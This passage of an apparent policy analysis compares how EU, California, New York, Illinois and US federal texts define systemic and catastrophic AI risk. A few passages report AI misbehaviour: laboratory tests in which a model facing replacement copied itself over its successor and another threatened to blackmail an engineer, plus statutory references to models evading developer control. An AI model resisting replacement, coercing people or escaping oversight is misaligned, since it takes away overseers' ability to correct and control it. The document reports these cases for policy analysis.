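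The drafters gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires, and they thought other rules dealt better with some serious risks. They cited the Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The second reason is persuasive for a biased hiring tool, which the rules on high-risk systems cover, but less so for bias in the underlying model, which can pass unnoticed into hundreds of products for hiring, lending and content moderation. Hacker and colleagues use that case as an example of a truly systemic failure.

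In the March draft, the remaining risks were optional. They included risks to critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes, and "financial system stability", the area where the term "systemic risk" originated. The final text now requires providers to follow a set process to look for further systemic risks, starting from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise says that providers must always assess the four named risks and are expected to search for others. The examples of further risks now include concentration of power and "economic security", but no longer financial stability.

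A provider has to look for these other risks, but it can conclude that they are not systemic. For each one, it considers whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale. If a provider's new model favors men when it ranks job applicants, but its older and weaker models did so to the same degree, the provider can reasonably decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and analyze it no further. It must analyze the four named risks in every case. Hacker and colleagues are therefore right to doubt whether discrimination and other rights risks will get much attention, even though the final Code formally brought them back.

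They describe the result as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who gave equal weight to fundamental rights. The first group got most of what it wanted. By July 2025, the European Commission (2025) was describing systemic risks on its website as "risks from the most advanced models", which leaves out both effects on the market and the spread of harm. In everyday official use, "systemic risk" had come to mean much the same as "frontier risk".

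### The simplification package

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. The main change would delay the rules on high-risk AI systems. The proposal left the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and the classification rule in Article 51 unchanged, and Hacker and colleagues still treated the 2024 wording as current law in the paper they presented in June 2026.

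The package does affect systemic risk indirectly, where a general-purpose model is part of a very large platform or search engine. The Act's Recital 118 already presumes that a company that meets its duties under the Digital Services Act has also met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. According to Hacker and colleagues, Recital 15 of the Commission's proposal goes further and leaves advance investigations of these services entirely to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. Those officials have experience with illegal content and elections, but a chatbot inside a social network could also help someone plan a cyberattack. Hacker and colleagues argue that the arrangement can work only if a single assessment covers the model and the platform together, because a platform's recommendations can spread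 a model's harmful output to millions of people.

The proposed delay also weakens one reason for the Code's short list. The Code left discrimination partly to the rules on high-risk systems. Until those rules apply, people harmed by a biased model must rely mainly on older anti-discrimination laws and data protection law.

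## California's drafts from "critical harm" in SB 1047 to "catastrophic risk" in SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills on very large harms from AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it. California publishes every amended version of a bill, whereas the EU's negotiators worked out their definition of systemic risk largely in private. The Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, most recently on 22 August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The central term in the drafts first described a capability, then a harm, and in SB 53 a risk.

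| Version | Term | Harm threshold | Listed causes | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 7 February 2024 | "hazardous capability" | mass casualties for weapons, $500 million in damage for the next two causes | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes a model commits autonomously; comparable threats | before training, rule out a hazardous capability or take precautions |
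| SB 1047, 16 April 2024 | "hazardous capability" | the same | the same | ruling it out becomes optional and earns a "limited duty exemption" |
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | "hazardous capability" | the same | autonomous crimes must injure someone, or steal or damage property | give "reasonable assurance" instead of ruling it out |
| SB 1047, June committee amendments | "critical harm" | mass casualties, or $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | autonomous crimes must be serious or violent felonies | reasonable assurance; no exemption; audits from 2028 |
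| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | "critical harm" | the same | cyberattacks include those for which a model gives precise instructions; a wider range of crimes | reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; audits from 2026 |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | "catastrophic risk" | more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | four "dangerous capabilities" | publish a safety protocol and reports |
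| SB 53, 5 September 2025, as enacted | "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | three kinds of conduct by a model | publish a framework and reports, with less detail from smaller developers |

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Under the first text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause a listed harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. The bill already used the term "critical harm", but only as a cross-reference to that list. Like Anderljung and colleagues the year before, the drafters started with a model's capabilities.

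Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If so, the developer made what the bill called a "positive safety determination", which it had to certify under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. It also could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause a critical harm.

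This meant developers had to rule out an ability in a model that did not yet exist. Large models had repeatedly shown abilities that nobody had deliberately given them, so an honest developer at the frontier could rarely have made this certification. Developers were best placed to make it if their models would score below an existing safe model on every relevant test, which the bill expressly accepted as grounds for certification.

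The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *SB 1047* (2024), describes the bill as an attempt to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms". Legislative staff were therefore using "catastrophic" more than a year before "catastrophic risk" became the defined term. The bill's three sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the nonprofit that had released the statement on extinction. The first two also sponsored SB 53.

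On 16 April, Wiener amended the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) to make the safety determination optional, so a developer could skip it and take the precautions instead. The 5 June text replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". It also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

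According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of open-source models worried that only developers of closed models could comply with a rule requiring a full shutdown. A company cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so the June amendment addressed their concern by exempting models released under licenses open to everyone.

The term changed two weeks later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis dated 18 June, sets out amendments that removed the limited duty exemption, made "critical harm" a definition of its own, and added mass casualties to the clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. The drafters had apparently been thinking of cyberattacks as a financial danger. Under the February wording, an attack on hospital computers that killed a thousand people but did only $400 million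 in damage would have fallen outside the cyberattack clause, and prosecutors would have had to rely on the catch-all for threats of "comparable severity".

Under the new term, developers had to judge whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, rather than classify it as hazardous or not. This let them take safeguards into account. A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent would have had a hazardous capability under the earlier drafts, but it could now meet the standard if it reliably refused to help.

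### The August amendments and the duty of reasonable care

Wiener announced the largest set of concessions on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained them in a summary that names groups rather than companies. As a sponsor's employee, he had reason to present them as improvements. But Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, is specific about what each group had wanted:

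- Critics of "premature enforcement" got a rule that the state could seek civil penalties only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- People who objected to a new bureaucracy got rid of the proposed Frontier Model Division, although a board to oversee the rules remained.
- Startups and larger companies got rid of a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices.
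- Open-source developers got a permanent exemption for anyone who spends less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune (that is, further train) an existing model.

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. Anthropic had written to Wiener in July asking him to remove most enforcement before harm and the new regulator, and the amendments granted much of both requests. Crouse (2024) credited the company in the headline *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

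The most important change of wording was from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, which means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Reasonable assurance concerns the result, since a safety protocol has to give good grounds for believing that the model will not be too dangerous, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Calvin's reason for the change was that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

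Suppose a developer hires outside biologists to test its model, fixes what they find and follows industry best practices. A year after release, someone finds a trick that no tester had thought of and uses the model to make a pathogen that kills hundreds. Under the new standard, a court would consider the quality of the safety protocol and tests, and might conclude that a careful developer would not have done more. Under the old one, the attorney general could have argued that a protocol that missed such a danger had never provided reasonable assurance. The developer would still have had a defense, because the June text did not require certainty, so the practical difference was probably smaller than the argument over the two phrases suggested.

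The Senate Judiciary Committee had pointed out that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also stressed that the new standard was the default in common law and that nobody would have to prove a model safe. The bill's additions to existing law were mostly preventive. Developers had to write a protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

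The amended bill also kept a ban on releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would have applied however careful the developer had been. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a court could order a developer to fix a serious weakness, or stop sales until it did, before any critical harm had occurred. The August amendments therefore weakened the penalties a good deal but still let the state keep a dangerous model off the market.

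SB 1047's final definition of critical harm contained two exclusions that later reappeared in SB 53. The first excluded harm from information that was already public, which the August amendments narrowed to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for releasing a bioweapon. The resulting harm would still count as a critical harm, even if each paper was in a library. The second excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

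The changes did not satisfy every critic. Dane Grace, a manager at the security company Brinqa, called the bill "a complete piece of theater" that would penalize small players, SC Media reported. That seems unlikely, because the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to fine-tune. Small firms that build on other companies' open models had stronger grounds for complaint, since those companies might have released fewer of them. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August (Fortune, 2024), and the Senate agreed the next day.

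### The objection about present harms

In a letter that Crouse also reported, eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill and criticized its definition of critical harm. They and other opponents thought it gave speculative disasters priority over harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images.

The definition left those harms out. Its catch-all clause covered only "grave harms to public safety and security" as serious as the listed ones, so a biased hiring model could have rejected a million qualified people without causing a critical harm. The bill addressed only the most severe risks in the letter that opened the Assembly committee's analysis. In that letter, current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to manipulation, loss of control and human extinction.

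The committee also conceded that the bill was about "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It defended the bill mainly on cost, arguing that the duties fell on a few very rich companies and broadly matched what those companies already claimed to do. It called risk assessments and, in extreme cases, a ban on release "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. Wiener similarly described the requirements as aimed at well-resourced developers of the most powerful models.

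This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the bill would burden the industry, but not to the complaint about priorities. A better answer is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, where the committee noted that "dozens of bills" on AI were before the Legislature that spring. A law on biological weapons does not prevent a separate law on hiring software, and the two need different rules. The critics would have had a stronger case if SB 1047 had displaced other bills.

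Supporters also had a reply about evidence, which became more prominent in 2025. Legislative staff quoted the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma that rules based on thin evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The dilemma is real, but it supports light precautions more clearly than it supports a ban on release. The August amendments had made many of the precautions less burdensome but had kept the ban.

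### The veto of September 2024 and the expert report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length a year later, does not dismiss the danger. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he was willing to let California act without Congress. His objections were to the method:

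- By covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so.
- It did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how that was changing.

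The first objection is an argument for covering more models, while the second is an argument for regulating fewer uses. Regulating AI by its use, as Britain prefers to do, would satisfy the second objection but would miss a model that could help make a weapon.

Newsom's demand for evidence had more effect on what followed. He praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", and the US Commerce Department later used the word "demonstrable" in describing the work of its renamed AI institute. He also commissioned a study.

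Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead it. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2021 paper on foundation models, helped write it. The report recommended that policymakers look at "marginal risk", the danger that foundation models add beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. SB 1047's first draft had included a version of this test by requiring that a harm be much harder to cause without the model.

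The group emphasized transparency as a remedy. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks, so the group wanted them to disclose their assessments to officials and outside experts. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It warned that a capable system might get around its developer's oversight before release. The tobacco comparison shows why disclosure could help, but it is imperfect. Tobacco companies hid a harm that had already killed many people, whereas an AI company may not know whether its model is dangerous, in which case it has little to disclose.

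### SB 53 in July 2025

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the group finished. The early bill was mainly about protecting whistleblowers and planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and in July its subject line was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The Senate passed it 37 to 0, but that vote is poor evidence of support for the final law, because the rules requiring developers to publish their safety measures were added later, in the Assembly.

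The version of 8 July turned SB 53 into a bill about transparency. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a large developer's foundation model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The committee's introduction speaks of "more than 100 deaths", but serious injuries counted too. The harm had to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a "dangerous capability", which the bill defined separately as the capacity to:

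- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- commit extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention;
- evade the control of the developer or user.

The last item, escape from control, was new. SB 1047's list had covered crimes that a model committed with little supervision, but had not named escape itself as a cause of harm. Adding it brought the list closer to the one in Biden's 2023 executive order.

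The July draft allowed developers to release a model however great the danger, but if the release would pose a catastrophic risk, they had to publish their reasons for going ahead. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. The publication requirement was odd, because few companies would publicly admit that a new product might kill a hundred people, and the final law does not contain it.

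At its July hearing the committee strengthened the draft by adding third-party audits from 2030 and a duty to report imminent dangers to law enforcement within 24 hours. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut their models down, though the bill did not require that they have this ability. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

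### The September amendments

Wiener's amendments of 5 September removed much of what the committee had added. They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of publishing their assessments of models they used only internally, developers would send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential. The theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury. The committee said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns".

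The Legislature moved the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. A risk now had to involve an incident in which a model did one of the listed things, rather than one in which it was only capable of doing them. The phrase "dangerous capability" disappeared from the bill, as "dangerous" had from the Bletchley Declaration. This was the second time the Legislature had started with a term for capability and then abandoned it. Developers must still assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

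SB 53's cyberattack clause narrowed the most between drafts. The July draft included assisting in an attack, but the September text covers only attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a model wrote code that a gang then used to shut down a power grid, the July definition would have applied, but the final one probably would not. SB 1047 had covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

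One change instead widened the definition, by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. The committee's long list of amendments does not mention this change. It may have been a concession to supporters who were losing the audits, but there is no public evidence for that.

The amendments also excluded three kinds of risk from the definition: risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first and third exclusions derive from SB 1047, and the second is new. The committee said the definition applied the report's test of marginal risk, because each kind of conduct had previously required an expert. This is true of making a pathogen or planning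 a cyberattack, but the argument does not really fit a model that evades its developer's control, because no human expert did that before.

The committee's analysis lists a fourth exclusion that is not in the enacted definition, "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity", meaning a fall in the value of a company's shares. Read literally, this could exempt any disaster that also lowered share prices, as nearly every large disaster would. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, a separate section provides only that a loss of equity value "does not count as damage to or loss of property".

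Leaving lost share value out of the damage total is different from ignoring the risk that caused the loss. If a model caused a cyberattack that did $400 million in physical damage and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, the shareholders' loss would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. If the attack did $1.2 billion in physical damage, it would meet the threshold whatever happened to the shares. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the separate threshold for deaths. The committee described the rule correctly elsewhere, so its list was probably just carelessly worded. The amendments had been printed only late the week before, and other passages of the analysis still used phrases from the July draft.

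The final law also contains two definitions of catastrophic risk, whether through haste or caution. The definition for published reports concerns frontier models, while the whistleblower definition in the Labor Code still concerns foundation models generally, as the July draft did. An employee can therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger from a smaller model even if the company does not have to mention that danger in its reports.

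The Senate approved the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The title of the Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented a law on catastrophic risk as good for the state's AI industry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom also recommended the law as a model for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

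### What changed when "harm" became "risk"

SB 1047 used the word "risk" in its duties rather than its definition, requiring developers to prevent an *unreasonable* risk of critical harm. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, a court has to weigh the danger against the model's benefits and the cost of making it safer. SB 53 put "risk" into the defined term and replaced "unreasonable" with "foreseeable and material". A court now has to ask only whether someone could have anticipated the danger and whether it was more than trivial.

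A model that is very good at designing antibiotics could also help someone make a pathogen if they got past its safeguards. Under SB 1047, lawyers would have argued over whether the antibiotics made the remaining danger acceptable, and the outcome would have decided whether the company could sell the model. Under SB 53, the same danger may well be a catastrophic risk, but the company can still sell the model. If it is a large developer, it has to summarize its assessment of the risk in a published report.

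The change from "harm" to "risk" also made enforcement possible before anyone was hurt. After its August amendments, SB 1047 would have allowed civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, even if its models are harmless. SB 53's penalties are smaller, however, with a maximum of $1 million. For a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million.

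SB 53's trigger is broader than SB 1047's in some ways and narrower in others. It replaces the undefined phrase "mass casualties" with a fixed and fairly low number of casualties, includes serious injuries, explicitly covers evasion of control, and doesn't require a cyberattack to hit critical infrastructure. But the damage threshold is twice as high, the catch-all for comparable harms is gone, and harm from several related incidents can no longer be added together.

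The broader parts of the definition were easier to accept because less depended on them. Under SB 1047 in 2024, a finding that a model met the standard could have stopped its release, so a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training had a strong reason to contest the definition. Under SB 53 in 2025, the same company would have to explain its methods, which the largest developers had already promised to do at Seoul. Anthropic, which had negotiated over SB 1047, supported SB 53. Some trade groups still opposed it, and the exclusions and the narrower cyberattack clause show that the wording still mattered to them.

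The main obstacle had been the governor rather than the legislature. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, a wider margin than SB 53 received in its final form. The reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 only partly explain why he later signed SB 53. SB 53 still covers only the largest models, and its requirements still don't depend on where a company uses them. It even includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which was Newsom's first objection to SB 1047.

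Newsom's demand for evidence was easier to meet by then. The committee's September analysis described experiments published since the veto. In one, a model due for replacement copied itself over the newer version. In another, a model facing replacement threatened to blackmail the engineer in charge. The committee noted that these were laboratory tests and that experts disagreed about what they meant, but supporters of SB 1047 had less evidence to cite in June 2024. The new evidence would have supported a ban on dangerous releases at least as well as a duty to publish, so the lighter duty probably mattered more to Newsom than the experiments.

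## Definitions copied by New York, Illinois and Congress

Newsom recommended SB 53 as a model for other states when he signed it, and within ten months New York and Illinois had laws with much the same vocabulary. Members of Congress then put a close copy of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk into two federal texts that would displace the state laws.

A definition is harder to remove once several statutes contain it, so copying is some evidence that a term has lasted. It is weaker evidence that anyone thinks the definition is right, because a legislature may copy another state's wording only so that companies can follow one rule in both places. In that case, the two laws reflect a single judgment. The changes legislatures made to the copied wording are more informative, as are the parts they kept but could easily have changed.

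### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still mainly a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Its central term was "critical harm", as in the California bill Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier. A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a model's conduct involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from a model acting autonomously. Large developers could not release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and they had to hire an outside auditor every year. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, compares the versions of the act.

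New York had passed the two most demanding parts of SB 1047, but they never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the month of Trump's order against state AI laws, on the condition that lawmakers amend it the following year. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban on release and the audits, and adopted California's terms, replacing "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and the "safety and security protocol" that developers would publish with a "frontier AI framework". They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Cooley describes the new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from SB 53.

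Cooley describes the RAISE Act amendment as a substantial overhaul, which is more accurate than Morrison Foerster's account because the amendment removed the state's power to keep a model off the market. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact", which is fair, since both versions required large developers to publish a safety document.

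The new definition is wider because the threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. An accident that seriously injured 70 people would not have been a critical harm under the original act, but the risk of one can now be a catastrophic risk, which a large developer has to assess and summarize in public. If a model's worst plausible accident would kill 10,000 people, the original act might have prohibited its release, while the amended act requires only the assessment and public summary. California's legislature had also widened its definition and dropped the prohibition on release six months earlier.

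New York did not copy everything:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, three times California's maximum.
- Large developers must file a statement that identifies their main owners, and pay toward the cost of supervision.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further reporting requirements.
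- The amended act has no whistleblower protections, although the original did and California's law does.

These differences all concern duties and enforcement. Morrison Foerster finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. New York's lawmakers could presumably have kept their own figure of 100 casualties, since they had just spent months renegotiating the act and had departed from California on deadlines, penalties and supervision. The identical definition lets a company use one risk assessment in both states.

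### What Illinois added

Illinois's SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and New York. Its main addition is a requirement for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

California and New York had both dropped audits, but Illinois brought them back within months using existing vocabulary. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, the Washington think tank CSIS concluded that the strictest state proposals had failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. The RAISE Act's history fits that pattern well. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed just after the period CSIS studied, fits it less well because it starts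 with the modest version and makes it stricter.

Copying definitions can help legislators who want stronger rules. Illinois could concentrate on whether someone should check a developer's work because two other states had already settled on what the developer had to assess.

### Two federal texts in seven weeks

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which covered frontier models, education, jobs, cybersecurity and research. On 23 July, they and four other members from both parties introduced its rules on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called seven weeks from draft to bill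 fast for Congress on any subject.

| Element | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "critical harm" | "catastrophic risk" | "catastrophic risk" | "catastrophic risk" |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | more than 50 | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Property damage | at least $1 billion | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
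| Harm from a single incident | not required | required | not required | required |
| Help with weapons | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | the same, if the help is "expert-level" | the same, if the help is "not publicly available" | as in the June draft, with cyber weapons added |

Both federal texts keep California's thresholds for casualties and damage. They also keep its definition of a foundation model, so the European Parliament's 2023 wording, which the EU abandoned, may end up in American federal law.

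Unlike SB 53, the June draft did not require a single incident, so separate harms could be added together. For example, it would have covered the risk of a model tricking 60,000 people out of $20,000 each, a total of $1.2 billion, without human supervision. SB 53 covers that risk only if all the thefts count as one incident. The draft also left out two of SB 53's three exclusions, keeping only the one for lawful activity of the federal government. Its causation requirement may have been narrower, because the harm had to occur "as a result of" the model's conduct, whereas under SB 53 the model only needs to contribute materially.

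The July bill reversed all of these changes. It restored the requirements of a single incident and a material contribution, the missing exclusions, and California's rule that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. This is better evidence than New York's amendment that California's definition is durable, because the federal drafters had written their own version and then, after seven weeks of comments, moved most of the way back to California's.

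They used "not publicly available" instead of returning to "expert-level". The test is whether people could already get a model's help with a weapon elsewhere, rather than how good that help is. A patient explanation of a technique from an open textbook might count as expert-level, but the federal definition would probably exclude it. California's exclusion for public information would often have the same result. A simple unpublished tip could count under the federal wording even though no expert would find it impressive.

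Whether a model meets the federal definition may also depend on what other AI models provide. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a nerve agent, the same kind of help from a new commercial model is arguably "publicly available", and the new model would then not meet this part of the definition. The July bill's exclusion for public information applies only if people can find the information in "a source other than a foundation model", so a court would probably read the two provisions together and disregard the downloadable model. The June draft had no such exclusion to guide a court.

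The FRONTIER Act's addition of cyber weapons has larger consequences, because SB 53 probably leaves out cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help. Under the federal bill, help in developing a "cyber weapon" counts even when people plan and direct the attack, provided the help is not publicly available and the expected harm is large enough. The addition restores much of what California's legislature cut in September 2025. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", which may cause trouble because security researchers routinely write code that exploits flaws to show that the flaws are real.

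Congress also copied from New York. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it occurred, and Morrison Foerster uses the same words to describe New York's rule. Large developers would have to file a statement with the Commerce Department naming anyone who owns at least 5 percent of a privately held developer or 50 percent of a publicly traded one, the same figures as in New York. The bill's annual compliance audit resembles the one that New York had dropped and Illinois had just enacted.

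### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The state laws define catastrophic risk but not how much of it is acceptable. Both federal texts try to set that limit by defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

For example, a model might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 20,000 people, an expected loss of 20 lives. If its use in medicine will probably save 500 lives, the model passes easily, although many people would not accept those odds of a massacre. Likely, widespread benefits can outweigh an unlikely but very bad outcome, and the benefits of a successful general-purpose model will nearly always look large. The definition does not specify whose benefits count, or whether they include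 the developer's profits.

The federal wording also sets a lower standard than "unreasonable risk", the phrase in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, because it leaves out the cost of making the model safer. If a cheap safeguard would halve the chance of the attack, declining to install it might well be unreasonable. But the model in the example would meet the federal standard without it, since its benefits already outweigh the risk. The federal wording has the advantage of stating what is being compared, while "unreasonable" leaves this to judges.

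The July bill applies the standard mainly to the work of inspectors. A "very large" developer (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) must hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". The organization assesses whether the developer's precautions reach acceptable levels and recommends corrections. The developer must reply in writing within 14 days, describing what it has done or intends to do. A developer that cooperates with the organization, replies on time and files honest reports does not face the bill's listed penalties merely for having inadequate precautions, although regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. The organization can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to be below the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

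### "Imminent catastrophic risk" and emergency orders

If the risk is imminent, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release, or use inside the company. No state law now in force allows this on the ground of catastrophic risk.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there were no time for that, the secretary could issue the order first. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. Orders would normally extend to modified copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten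 years.

The June draft used "imminent catastrophic risk" in a rule about when inspectors had to refer a case to prosecutors, but did not define it. The July bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording is poorly chosen, because a risk can be present before any harm is imminent. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen poses a present risk from the day it acquires the ability, even if nobody has asked it to. Read literally, the definition would let the secretary suspend any model that poses a catastrophic risk.

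The sponsors more likely meant that the harm itself must be imminent. A court would probably agree, given the word "emergency" and the short time limits. But the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds, so the secretary's reading could stand for several weeks. Replacing "catastrophic risk" with "death, injury or damage" in this one definition would solve most of the problem.

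Developers would get two protections in return. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not use a broader emergency law for that purpose, though it might still act on other grounds. At the company's hearing, the secretary would have to prove that the evidence supports the order.

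The federal bill, which has a Republican sponsor, brings back a version of the power to keep a dangerous model off the market and ties it to California's definition. Unlike SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, it does not ban release itself, so a developer can release a model unless the secretary intervenes. If the bill passes, companies will have far more reason to dispute phrases such as "materially contribute" than they have had under the state laws.

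### How the federal texts would displace state law

The two federal texts use different methods to preempt state law. Section 121 of the June draft would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would have covered small models as well as frontier ones, and every kind of risk. It would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated the use of models and enforced their general laws.

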